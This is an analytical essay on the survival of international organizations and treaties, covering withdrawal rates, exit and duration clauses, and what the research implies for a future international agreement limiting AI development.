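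Of the factors that affect how long an organization lasts, its function is probably the most relevant to AI. Technical bodies set standards for things like weights and postal rates, which every member needs and few governments fight over. When one does end, a successor often takes over. Security organizations tend to be dissolved or fall into disuse without being replaced. An agency that inspected data centres would employ engineers, but its work would affect the balance of power between its members, so for forecasting it belongs with the security organizations.

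### The 47 organizations of 1914

The First World War allows a simpler comparison because it affected every existing organization at the same time. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 16 of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914 as probable casualties because they had stopped functioning by 1929, though her separate figures for the war years and the following decade add up to 17.

Of the 25 global organizations, 4 died, compared with 9 of the 12 European ones. Only 2 of the 19 technical bodies died, while 6 of the 10 economic ones and both security organizations did. The survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, and those that died had 7. These membership figures predate the war, so they aren't skewed by members leaving organizations that were failing during it. But the numbers are small and the features overlap, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from size and how much from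 having members outside Europe.

A technical purpose didn't always help an organization survive. In 1902 nine countries founded a secretariat to standardize the names of drugs. The war cut its funding and made travel difficult, and the secretariat soon stopped working. The World Health Organization took on the task after 1948.

Of the 31 organizations that survived the First World War, 18 also survived the Second, and 14 still existed when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni wrote. Those 14 include the International Telecommunication Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Their average membership grew from 18 in 1914 to 125 in 2015.

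### Does age protect an organization?

The share of organizations surviving falls quickly in the first thirty years after founding, more slowly between thirty and fifty, and then levels off. Debre and Dijkstra find a similar pattern, in which an organization's risk of ending stabilizes at around forty years.

Older organizations may benefit from accumulated expertise and routines, and also from having been first in their field, because later organizations have to follow the standards they set. The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865, and several later telecommunications bodies ceded their functions to it.

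Hidden fragility and different founding circumstances could explain part of this pattern. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also notes that very few organizations have reached 100, so the curve is uncertain at the oldest ages. Age made almost no difference to survival among the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, as the survivors averaged 23 years old and the others 22.

In her later article, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that being young is most dangerous for an organization during a crisis. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organizations less than ten years old died, about twice the overall rate of 27%. But in the crisis of 1914–23 young organizations died at the same rate as the rest, and in that of 1989–98 they died at a lower rate (10%, compared with 18% overall). Most of the evidence for her argument therefore comes from the Second World War. That precedent is still worrying for a new AI agreement,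 because AI itself could cause a rapid shift in power during the agreement's first decade.

### Flexible treaties and large secretariats

States often write flexibility into a treaty so it can survive changes they didn't foresee. Debre and Dijkstra tested whether this works for organizations. They coded whether each founding treaty allowed withdrawal or reservations, left its mandate imprecise, provided for amendment or a fixed end date, and permitted majority voting. Of their 150 organizations, 89 still existed in 2014, 36 had ended, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined another body.

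Neither the combined flexibility score nor the separate measures of withdrawal, precision and amendment had a clear effect on survival. This is only weak evidence that flexibility doesn't help, because 36 deaths are too few to rule out large effects. Given the standard error in the model for 1945–2014, flexibility could have done anything from cutting the hazard of death by 63% to more than tripling it.

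Majority voting was a partial exception. Organizations that used it were more likely to die in their first years than those that required consensus, but less likely to after about a decade. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions take time to settle, and that majorities can then prevent deadlock.

Secretariat size had a much clearer effect. In the same model, organizations with more than 50 staff had a hazard of death about 89% lower than smaller ones. A large staff can broker compromises between members, find new work in a crisis or lobby for money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more.

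The effect of staff size on survival may be smaller than it looks. States give large staffs to organizations they value, and would probably protect those organizations anyway. Staff numbers were also hard to find for many defunct organizations. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organization as small when the literature gave no indication of a sizable staff, so they may have counted some large ones as small. Hiring more than 50 people wouldn't by itself make a new AI agency durable.

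Giving an organization strong powers doesn't seem to guarantee its survival either. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni scored organizations from 0 to 3 on whether they had central dispute resolution, monitoring and enforcement. Those that died between 1939 and 1949 scored slightly higher than the survivors, at 0.6 against 0.4. Between 1968 and 1978, the survivors scored higher.

The two research projects also reached different findings about war, but they measured different things. Debre and Dijkstra found that armed conflict between members had no significant effect on whether an organization died, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that many more organizations died during the world wars. A border war between two members of a large organization may leave it intact, but a world war changes the distribution of power and cuts off money and travel for everyone. Debre and Dijkstra accept that such shocks matter,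 but think they mainly threaten organizations with small secretariats.

### Major organizations that died

Dijkstra and Debre class an organization as major if it has at least half of all states as members, strong powers such as a court, or at least 50 staff. Of the 534 organizations in their source, 153 were major. Sixteen of these, or 10%, had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. After checking doubtful cases, they added five more deaths among major organizations, bringing the total to 21, or roughly 14%.

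States usually keep a major organization that has lost its purpose or performs badly, because they can use its staff and procedures for something else, as NATO's members did after the Cold War, or because they may decide that a replacement would cost too much. The staff can also look for new tasks or resist closure.

These defences failed in 21 cases. Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization, and the Warsaw Pact lost their reason to exist when Soviet power collapsed. States replaced the League of Nations because they thought it had failed badly enough to justify starting again. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, far above the threshold that seemed to protect organizations, but its members closed it three years later because they considered its task largely finished. Other causes included mismanagement, privatization and competition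 from similar bodies.

The League and the refugee organization suggest two risks for an AI agency. States might abandon it if it failed to stop a dangerous project, or close it if it succeeded and the danger no longer seemed pressing.

### Organizations that survive without doing much

One of the 21 is the Arab Maghreb Union. Dijkstra and Debre treat it as dead, saying it had not met since 2007, but Gray reports a full meeting in 2012.

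Gray's zombies are a bigger problem for measuring whether cooperation continues. Only around 58% of the surviving economic organizations in her data were making progress towards their goals. If the same share applied to the 343 survivors in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, about 200 of the original 561 organizations, or 35%, would still be making progress, compared with the 61% that formally exist. This is a rough guess, because Gray studied only economic organizations since 1950, and technical bodies may well be more active.

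Gray found that organizations stayed active when they had capable staff and a secretariat that could act on its own. This fits Debre and Dijkstra's result on secretariat size.

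## How often states withdraw from multilateral treaties

States rarely leave multilateral treaties. For every thousand ratifications that the United Nations recorded between 1945 and 2010, there were about eight cases of one state leaving while the others stayed. But this rate counts every departure equally, and losing one of the few states able to build the most advanced AI systems would harm a limit on AI more than losing an average member would harm most treaties.

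### Two counts of withdrawals

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) compiles the multilateral treaty ratifications and withdrawals recorded in the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties. The draft of the study lists 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties from 1945 to 2010, and 1,430 withdrawals. In 572 of the withdrawals, one state left while the other parties remained bound. Schmidt calls these unilateral exits, to distinguish them from coordinated ones such as the joint termination of the Warsaw Pact. Unilateral exits equal 0.8% of ratifications, and all withdrawals equal 1.9%.

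An earlier count, in Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005), looks much higher. It found 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, a ratio of 4.8%. Helfer didn't separate unilateral exits from coordinated ones, so his 1,547 is comparable to Schmidt's 1,430, not to the 572. He also included exits from treaties as old as 1900, but left out treaties without an exit clause and withdrawal notices that states cancelled before they took effect. Schmidt's ratification total is more than twice as large as Helfer's for a period only six years longer, so the two probably didn't count the same set of documents.

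The risk that a state will leave a given treaty in any one year is small on either count. In ten of the twelve five-year periods Helfer examined, withdrawals equaled between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications registered up to then, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. The number of withdrawals grew over the decades, but mostly because there were more states and more treaties to leave.

Both counts are incomplete. Schmidt's data omit states that stop complying without giving notice, and Helfer's omit threats to withdraw, which can be effective. The United States once used such a threat to change the rules on airlines' liability. It gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on air travel, and cancelled the notice after getting what it wanted.

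### From ratifications to treaties

The more members a treaty has, the more likely it is to lose at least one. Schmidt's totals average about 29 ratifications and 0.22 unilateral exits per treaty. If exits were spread randomly across treaties, about 20% of treaties would have lost at least one member. The actual share is lower because exits cluster in certain treaties. Schmidt counted 222 initial exits, meaning the first from a given treaty, so at most 9% of treaties lost a member through unilateral exit. That upper limit is still more than ten times the exit rate per ratification.

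Helfer also found that withdrawals cluster in a few treaties. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member by the end of 2004. He took this to suggest that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their parties, who then leave as a group.

The 3.5% figure is too low to use as a forecast because many of these treaties were young. Of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14% had lost at least one member. Helfer suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, after which states begin to leave. His data can't establish this, because newer treaties had less time to lose members, and one concluded in 2003 had at most two years. If the chance of a first exit was the same every year, the 14% implies an annual chance of about 0.26%, or roughly an 8% chance that a treaty loses at least one member within thirty years.

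For an AI restraint agreement, 8% is probably still too optimistic. Many treaties require little of their members, but a limit on AI would forbid something that several governments and many companies want very much.

The subject of a treaty also matters. Schmidt's draft gives enough detail to compare first exits in four areas, although some treaties fall into more than one:

| Subject | Treaties | First exits | First exits per 100 treaties |
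|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19 |
| Economic | 1,049 | 121 | 12 |
| Environmental | 454 | 39 | 9 |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4 |

States left human rights treaties most often, perhaps because leaving them has few consequences for other countries. Some states left to try to change the terms. Helfer describes how Caribbean governments left a human rights treaty and then tried to rejoin with a reservation covering the death penalty.

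The low withdrawal figure for security treaties is encouraging, but it is based on only nine withdrawals and doesn't measure cheating. A government that wants to escape a security treaty may prefer to break it quietly, because giving formal notice would reveal its plans to rivals. Bilateral alliances ended most often through violation.

Even one exit can remove most of a treaty's restraint. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) discusses Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission. Japan left in 2019 after lobbying for years to lift the commission's moratorium on commercial whaling. A dataset of organizations records the commission as surviving, and its remaining members probably agree with each other more than before. But the moratorium no longer binds Japan, one of the countries that most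 wanted to hunt whales. Similarly, if a country with a leading AI industry left an agreement limiting training runs, the agreement could keep nearly all its members and restrain very little.

### Why states leave, and what it costs them

The best evidence on why states leave concerns withdrawals from international organizations. Summarizing their earlier work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that states left mainly because their preferences had drifted away from those of the other members or because other members had already left. Levels of democracy in the country and across the organization also mattered, but nationalism did not, at least between 1975 and 2014. Researchers disagree about whether organizations with more authority lose more members.

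It is hard to tell how much one state's exit causes others to follow, because a single event can lead several states to leave at once. In 2004, the Central European Free Trade Agreement lost 63% of its membership when Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia left to join the European Union. The agreement soon gained six new members.

The causal link might be stronger for an AI limit, because once one major developer is free to go ahead, the others have more to lose by holding back. That incentive is weak or absent in most of the organizations studied.

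The design of a treaty may matter too. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, by Bang-Jensen, describes two patterns of exit, pragmatic and principled. She argues that a state's tendency towards either depends on domestic factors, such as political trust, combined with how legalized the treaty is. Political scientists usually take legalization to mean how binding and precise the rules are, and how much authority the parties delegate to bodies such as courts. If Bang-Jensen is right, the same clause could have different effects in different countries.

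States might also stay because they fear the consequences of leaving. Schmidt used the 222 initial exits to test for one such consequence, that other states become less willing to join treaties with the leaver. Schmidt counted how many treaties each state ratified per year, including only treaties to which the leaver already belonged.

Because ratifications might be falling everywhere, Schmidt compared the change in that number after an exit between states that belonged to the abandoned treaty and states that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, members go from joining 2.0 of the leaver's treaties a year to 1.7, while non-members go from 2.0 to 1.9. Members' ratifications fall by 0.3, but non-members' also fall by 0.1, so the exit accounts for the remaining 0.2, or 10% of the original rate.

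The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the exit. To make this more plausible, Schmidt matched members with non-members that had similar power, trade and levels of democracy, and had cooperated with the leaver to a similar extent in the previous four years. Schmidt also reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier and found no significant fall in cooperation before the real date. A slow deterioration before the exit therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, though relations could still have worsened for some other reason at the moment of exit.

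In the published article, a treaty's remaining members ratified 7–8% fewer treaties with a state that had left it. In the draft, the average drop is 7.9% over seven years, which for an average treaty with about 25 members means 339 ratifications instead of 368. The drop grows from 5.3% one year after the exit to 9.8% after four years.

Non-members didn't change their behaviour significantly. This doesn't fit well with the theory that leaving a treaty damages a state's reputation with all governments, because they can all see who has left. Schmidt's explanation is that members experience the broken commitment directly and are harmed by it. When France left an agreement on the status of NATO forces in 1966, its allies were angry and tried to punish it, even though they had known it would leave.

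The 7.9% is an average that includes exits from unimportant treaties. Schmidt found a larger effect for exits that attracted more public attention, and exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. For both reasons, leaving an AI agreement would probably reduce cooperation more than the average exit does. But 29 fewer ratifications over seven years is a small loss for a government that expects a decisive military or economic lead, so fear of losing cooperation probably wouldn't keep such a government in the agreement.

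### When withdrawals end an organization

Most organizations survive the loss of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, during which 136 died, not counting replacements or mergers. Only 7% of the deaths came after a member had withdrawn, and about 13% of withdrawals were from organizations that later died. They found no significant effect of an average member's exit on the risk of death.

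In an earlier draft of their article, Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated that an organization was about three times as likely to die when a third of its members left, but in the published version neither the number nor the share of members that left has a significant effect on the organization's survival.

Cases like the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance, probably explain much of the change. Turkey, Pakistan and Iran announced their withdrawal in 1979, and the organization ended that year. The withdrawals and the end of the organization were practically the same event, so the published analysis omits this organization and one other. It also relates the number of organizations that end each year to withdrawals in the year before, which makes it harder to confuse the two.

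Withdrawals by more than 30% of members are rare, so the published estimate is too imprecise to show that mass exits are safe. Given its standard error, the departure of 30% of members could have any effect from cutting the hazard of death by about 60% to raising it ninefold.

Which member left had a clearer effect. When a founding member left, the hazard in the following year was about five times as high, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 20. Founders may take some of the organization's legitimacy with them, or they may leave because it is already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council when its treaty came up for renewal in 1982. New technology had reduced demand for tin, and producers outside the council were adding to supply. The council could no longer hold up the price, and it ended in 1990. An AI limit would face a similar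 problem if companies in non-member countries could supply what its members had agreed not to build.

Organizations that lost an economically powerful member, by contrast, were less likely to die. Of the 51 organizations in this position, 44 survived and 5 died. The estimated hazard after such an exit is practically zero in the statistical model, but an estimate that extreme usually means that no organization in the group died in the single year the model covers. It therefore doesn't show that an agreement will always survive the loss of a major power.

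Part of the explanation is that powerful states often come back. They returned after 49% of their exits, compared with 40% for all states, though a United Nations University summary of research on exits puts the overall figure at about half. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, all of which survived, and later rejoined six. It announced its exit from UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in 1983 and returned twenty years later, citing the agency's reforms.

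For the six organizations that the United States rejoined, the median gap between announcing its withdrawal and returning was 14 years. An organization can take a member back even after twenty years, but an AI restraint agreement might not survive such a long absence, because 14 years is probably long enough for a state to build whatever the agreement had prohibited.

An organization can also survive a member's withdrawal by reforming. The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, which cost the agency a quarter of its budget. The agency cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the changes. In later work, Schmidt found that withdrawal from a treaty similarly speeds up reform of that treaty but slows reform elsewhere.

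But reform may give the departing state what it wants. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave special benefits to developing countries. They then ratified the new World Trade Organization agreement as a single package. Helfer describes this as a strategy that forced developing countries to accept a broad set of obligations that favoured the United States and Europe. If a leading AI power used the same strategy, an AI restraint agreement might survive, but with a much looser limit.

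### When the leaver is indispensable

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count a state as economically powerful if it is in the top fifth of an organization's members by GDP or among its three largest economies. In a small organization of poor countries, a fairly poor country can qualify. A state can therefore meet this definition without being indispensable. For restraint agreements, the important question is whether the remaining members can still achieve their purpose after a state leaves.

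In 1991 Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association lost market power and money, and its remaining members dissolved it. An agreement on AI chips or computing power might similarly depend on a few suppliers.

In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) tested this idea on 115 US withdrawals from multilateral institutions between 1945 and 2020. His broad definition of withdrawal includes signing an agreement and then failing to ratify it, or cutting off all funding. He called an institution resilient if its membership, its members' commitment and its regular meetings all held up after the withdrawal. He usually compared the ten years before the withdrawal with the ten years after.

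About 65% of the institutions were resilient. The figure was 80% for organizations but 55% for agreements, which suggests that an AI treaty without a permanent body would be less resilient. Institutions with precise rules, large secretariats or enforcement powers were more resilient, as were those with several other powerful members.

Where the United States was essential to solving the problem, or actively undermined the institution after leaving, the estimated chance of resilience was 29 percentage points lower. This effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because Heinkelmann-Wild judged how essential the United States was partly from press reports and other accounts of whether cooperation was still worthwhile without it. If an institution was visibly falling apart, he would have been more likely to class the United States as essential to it.

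Two of his examples illustrate the difference. After the first Trump administration left the Paris Agreement on climate change, the remaining members deepened its provisions. After it left the Iran nuclear deal, Iran stopped complying. Members of the Paris Agreement can keep cutting emissions when one country drops out, even if the cuts achieve less. Iran had accepted limits in exchange for something the United States was no longer providing. If two or three countries limit AI mainly because the others do, the result of any one of them leaving would probably be more like the Iran case.

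### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently left, or announced that it will leave, many more international bodies. According to an article critical of the policy (The Nation, 2026), these include an agreement against piracy in Asia and two groups that mainly provide market data, one on lead and zinc and the other on cotton. The remaining members can still exchange information, though they will have less of it without the United States. Forecasters could therefore learn little about a limit on AI from the survival of bodies like these.

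It isn't clear that exits are becoming more common over the long run. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 488 exits from international organizations since 1914, about four a year, and conclude that the number is not increasing. They also mention recent announcements of withdrawals from dozens of bodies. Even two dozen would be more than five years' worth at the historical rate, but some of those bodies may not meet their definition of an organization, and states don't always follow through on an announcement. During his first term, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, but the union reformed during the waiting period and the United States stayed. He also announced a withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which President Biden reversed before it took effect.

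Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, expects few other countries to copy the United States and thinks the Paris Agreement will probably continue without it. Her argument is mainly about public opinion. A withdrawal announcement tends to reduce support for a particular form of cooperation among the leader's followers, but global support stays largely intact. Governments can still leave against the wishes of their publics, especially if they think a rival's exit has put them at a disadvantage. Heinkelmann-Wild's ten-year test of a 2026 withdrawal can't be completed until 2036.

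## How duration and withdrawal clauses affect survival

Most treaties contain clauses that set how long the treaty lasts or let a party leave after giving notice. Negotiators control these clauses, unlike wars or shifts in power. Researchers have learned a good deal about why states choose particular clauses, but much less about whether the clauses make agreements last longer.

### The legal defaults

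The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies rules for cases that a treaty's own text doesn't settle. States can end or leave a treaty by following its terms, or at any time if all the parties consent.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not withdraw on its own from a treaty that has no clause on termination or withdrawal, unless it shows that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.

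The drafters disagreed about which treaties imply a right to withdraw. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft for the UN's International Law Commission, thought states could leave trade treaties, military alliances and agreements on technical cooperation, but that disarmament treaties continue indefinitely. His lists divided the commission, and the final text omits them. The parties to an AI agreement without an exit clause could therefore dispute whether it counts as technical cooperation or disarmament.

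States that badly wanted to leave have done so even when an organization had no express exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations this way in 1965, as did the Soviet Union and eight of its allies when they left the World Health Organization during the Cold War. They returned within a few years and accepted that they had only been temporarily absent. Some scholars take this as evidence that such withdrawals are unlawful, but Helfer suggests that barring withdrawal may just be a poor way to keep states cooperating.

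The Convention also lets states respond to a material breach, in which a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a bilateral treaty, the injured state may suspend or end the agreement. In a multilateral one, the other parties must all agree to end it, but any of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A secret AI project might well meet that test, because each state's restraint depends on the restraint of the others.

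A fundamental change of circumstances is much harder to use as a reason for leaving a treaty. The change has to be unforeseen, remove an essential basis for the state's consent, and radically transform what the state still has to do. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses* that lawyers disagree about whether the rule is valid and usable in practice. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use the rule to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, even though communism had collapsed in both countries since they signed. Rapid progress in AI would probably be an even weaker reason for leaving an AI agreement, because the parties would have signed it in anticipation of that progress.

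### What withdrawal clauses require

Withdrawal clauses differ mainly in when a state may leave and how much notice it must give. Members of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time, while the Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years. Other treaties permit withdrawal only at fixed intervals or on a particular occasion. Under a few, a state leaves automatically when it ratifies a newer treaty.

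The most common notice periods for withdrawal are six and twelve months. The departing state has to keep complying until the period ends, and it remains responsible for earlier violations after it leaves. Under the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners and the wounded in war, a withdrawal announced during a conflict doesn't take effect until peace has come and the release of protected prisoners is complete. An AI agreement could similarly delay withdrawals during an international crisis, when a sudden exit might be most dangerous.

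Few treaties require a state to explain why it is leaving. Arms control treaties are the main exception, but they usually let the departing state decide whether its reasons are good enough. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, either party could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests".

A notice period also gives domestic opponents of withdrawal time to act. In October 2016, South Africa gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. In February 2017, a South African court ruled the notice unconstitutional, and the government revoked it before it took effect. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions have provisions on ending or leaving treaties, and 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits. In most other countries, the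 executive has acted alone. A one-year notice period could therefore seriously hinder withdrawal in some countries but have little effect in others.

### Why states choose a fixed term

Many states choose fixed terms for their agreements, even though binding themselves for longer is supposed to make their promises more credible. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos proposed an explanation in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, states learn only from experience how an agreement will divide the gains from cooperation, and a fixed term lets them renegotiate once they know more.

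Suppose two states can gain 100 a year between them from an agreement, while each would get 30 a year without one. They expect an even split, but there is a risk that after five years one will be getting 80 and the other 20. Under a permanent treaty, the state getting 20 would do better by breaking the agreement, and the other might refuse to renegotiate. A five-year term makes it harder to refuse, because the agreement ends unless both states sign again. If renegotiation reduces their combined gains by 10, it is still well worthwhile, because the agreement gives them 40 a year more together than they would get without it.

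If the worst likely split is 55 to 45, however, neither state would want to leave, and renegotiation would cost 10 just to move 5 a year from one to the other. A fixed term is also less useful when results vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If each state's gains rise and fall by 30 a year with the world economy, the states will learn little in five years about which of them the agreement favours.

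Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed with the states without nuclear weapons about how long it should last. According to Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law*, they were still negotiating the duration clause six years after talks began. The superpowers eventually accepted a 25-year term starting in 1970, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

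Koremenos concludes that when states are very uncertain about the consequences of cooperating, they won't reach an agreement without a fixed term. If she is right about this treaty, the alternative to a 25-year term was probably no treaty rather than a permanent one.

Her model has mixed implications for AI. Governments would be very unsure which of them a limit on AI would hurt most, and this uncertainty favours a short first term. But the parties would find it hard to separate the limit's effects from other changes in technology and the economy, so they might reach the renewal date without having learned much.

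An agreement can also end because of what the parties learn after signing it. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models two parties who don't know how disputes over unclear wording will turn out, and who can each quit at any time without a penalty. Both have to be fairly optimistic about the disputes to sign, and the agreement ends as soon as either becomes pessimistic enough. An AI treaty with a vague definition of a prohibited system might end this way if the first few rulings all went against the same country.

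### How common the clauses are

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos predicted that states would use fixed terms more often when they faced more uncertainty or were more averse to risk, and less often when such terms were more burdensome. Her predictions held up well in a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series.

Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) extends this work to 234 randomly selected agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Its opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, explains that one set of coders judged the problems the states faced and a separate set recorded the clauses the states chose. This reduces the risk that a coder who sees a fixed term will assume the states were uncertain.

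Both tests concern which clauses states choose, not how long the agreements lasted. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that this choice depends on the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate, as well as on uncertainty.

The table combines figures from Koremenos's studies with an older survey that Helfer cites.

| Provision | Share of agreements | Sample |
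|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration, all subjects | about two-thirds | 146 agreements |
| Fixed duration, economic | over 80% | economic agreements among the 234 |
| Fixed duration, environmental | just over half | environmental agreements among the 234 |
| Fixed duration, human rights | 44% | human rights agreements among the 146 |
| Withdrawal clause | 60% | 142 agreements |
| Withdrawal clause | nearly 90% | treaties registered with the UN, 1967–71 |
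| Notice period other than twelve months | more than half | Koremenos's sample |
| Flexibility of some kind | 96% | 234 agreements |

The two figures for withdrawal clauses are far apart, and Helfer doesn't explain the gap. He warns that a large majority of the 142 agreements are bilateral, so the 60% may be a poor guide to treaties with many members. Human rights agreements almost always had a withdrawal clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

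The effect of a fixed term depends on what happens when it expires. Many bilateral treaties continue automatically unless a party objects, so a government that does nothing stays in. Others end unless the parties extend them, so they can lapse because of a deadlock or a distracted legislature.

Suppose an agreement has ten-year terms, nobody breaks it during a term, and each renewal has an 80% chance of success. It needs two renewals to reach year 30, so its chance of getting there is 64%. An agreement with no expiry date would have the same chance if it had about a 1.5% chance of ending each year. If automatic continuation raised the chance of each renewal to 95%, the ten-year agreement's chance of reaching year 30 would be 90%.

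### Does easy withdrawal weaken an agreement?

Helfer gives arguments for and against strict withdrawal clauses. One argument for them is that if leaving is easy, governments may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Even before anyone leaves, a state that expects its partners to quit has less reason to spend money on complying. A strict clause may also keep out states that were never serious about the agreement.

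The opposing argument is that a withdrawal clause works as insurance. A government that can leave if things go badly may be more willing to sign, and may accept deeper obligations than it would in a permanent treaty. If its situation changes, it can leave openly instead of staying in and cheating, so the other parties at least know it has left.

For AI, this last point depends on what the other parties could do with the information. A year's notice would give them time to negotiate or prepare a response. But under a treaty with weak inspections, a state could start a prohibited project in secret and give notice only when the project was nearly finished.

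Few studies have tested either argument against data on how long agreements last. Debre and Dijkstra's results for international organizations were too imprecise to be conclusive. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with a specified duration were renegotiated more often, but not violated more often. This fits Koremenos's theory fairly well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a right to withdraw. Helfer's own count of withdrawals can't show how exit clauses affect survival, because he excluded treaties without them, leaving no comparison group.

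Much of the remaining research is about whether states sign treaties. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that withdrawal clauses with long notice periods should bring more states into environmental treaties. The clause assures each state that it can leave, while the long notice protects it from a partner's sudden exit. Even if this is correct, a treaty that attracts more members will not necessarily last longer. Helfer's claim about deeper obligations is also mainly theoretical, and he did not measure it.

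A clause that shortens an agreement's expected life could still be the better choice if it makes the agreement more likely to be signed. As an invented example, suppose an AI limit with easy withdrawal has a 60% chance of being signed and, if signed, a 50% chance of lasting 30 years. A stricter version has a 30% chance of being signed and then an 80% chance of lasting that long. The easy version has a 30% chance of both being signed and lasting 30 years, compared with 24% for the strict one. If the easy version's chance of lasting were only 35%, its overall chance would fall to 21%, below the strict version's. No study gives good estimates of these numbers.

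### Obligations that outlast membership

Leaving a treaty normally frees a state from future obligations once the notice period ends, but a survival clause keeps some of them in force for longer. Bilateral investment treaties, for example, often protect existing investments for another 10, 15 or 20 years. A company that has built a power plant abroad can't move it if the host government leaves the treaty, so protection that ended on withdrawal would be worth much less to the company.

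Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, study why states accept such different periods, from treaty to treaty, before they are legally free to leave. Like most of Koremenos's work, the paper is about why states choose a clause, not how the clause affects survival.

The multilateral Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, has one of the longest survival clauses. A state that leaves has to protect existing investments for another 20 years. Investors can enforce this themselves by taking the state to arbitration.

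Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016. The next year Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought a claim over Italy's refusal to let it produce oil in the Adriatic, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it about €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with the tribunal's composition, not because Italy had left the treaty.

This didn't deter other governments, many of which thought the treaty made it too expensive to phase out fossil fuels. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and the European Union itself left in June 2025. Germany's obligations to existing investors are due to run until December 2043. The survival clause may have given unhappy governments a reason to leave sooner, because the 20 years don't start until a state has left.

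In 2024 the EU and nearly all its members also tried to limit the clause's effect by declaring that it didn't apply to disputes between an EU investor and an EU state. Arbitration tribunals have mostly rejected similar arguments. Even if the declaration is valid, it can't remove the rights of investors from non-EU countries such as Japan.

In this case the clause did little to keep members in the treaty, but it preserved some of the treaty's legal force after they left. An AI agreement could similarly require a departing state to observe the limits for five more years, but enforcing that requirement would be difficult. The energy treaty gave private companies a financial reason to bring claims and a tribunal that could award damages. Governments would probably have to enforce an AI limit themselves, against a country that had just announced it no longer wanted to comply. Unless inspections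 continued after the exit, they might not know whether it was complying.

### Why the clauses are hard to evaluate

As with alliances, states choose clauses to suit their situation. If states that expect trouble insist on short terms, agreements with short terms will tend to end earlier even if the clause has no effect.

Take 200 invented agreements, half between friendly states and half between wary ones. Over 20 years, 80% of the friendly agreements survive and 40% of the wary ones do, whatever clause they contain. An agreement with a fixed term counts as surviving if the parties keep renewing it. Most of the wary states choose a fixed term and most of the friendly ones don't:

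| | Friendly states | Wary states | Total surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | 16 of 20 survive | 32 of 80 survive | 48 of 100 |
| No fixed term | 64 of 80 survive | 8 of 20 survive | 72 of 100 |

Only 48% of the agreements with fixed terms survive, compared with 72% of those without. Fixed terms therefore appear to do much harm, although they made no difference to any of these agreements. Even if fixed terms raised the chance of survival by ten percentage points for both groups, 58% of the agreements with them would survive, which is still well below 72%, so a helpful clause can look harmful.

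The comparison becomes fair if researchers look at friendly and wary states separately. But they have to measure wariness from outside, and governments may hide how little they trust each other. Researchers also have to measure it at the time of signing, because the agreement's failure could itself have soured relations later.

Expected changes in power create a similar problem. Meyer's *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up more by accepting terms that make exit difficult. Such a state would probably push for easy withdrawal. Shifts in power also made violations of alliances much more common. Researchers could therefore attribute an agreement's early end to its easy withdrawal terms when the real cause was a change in power that one party had expected.

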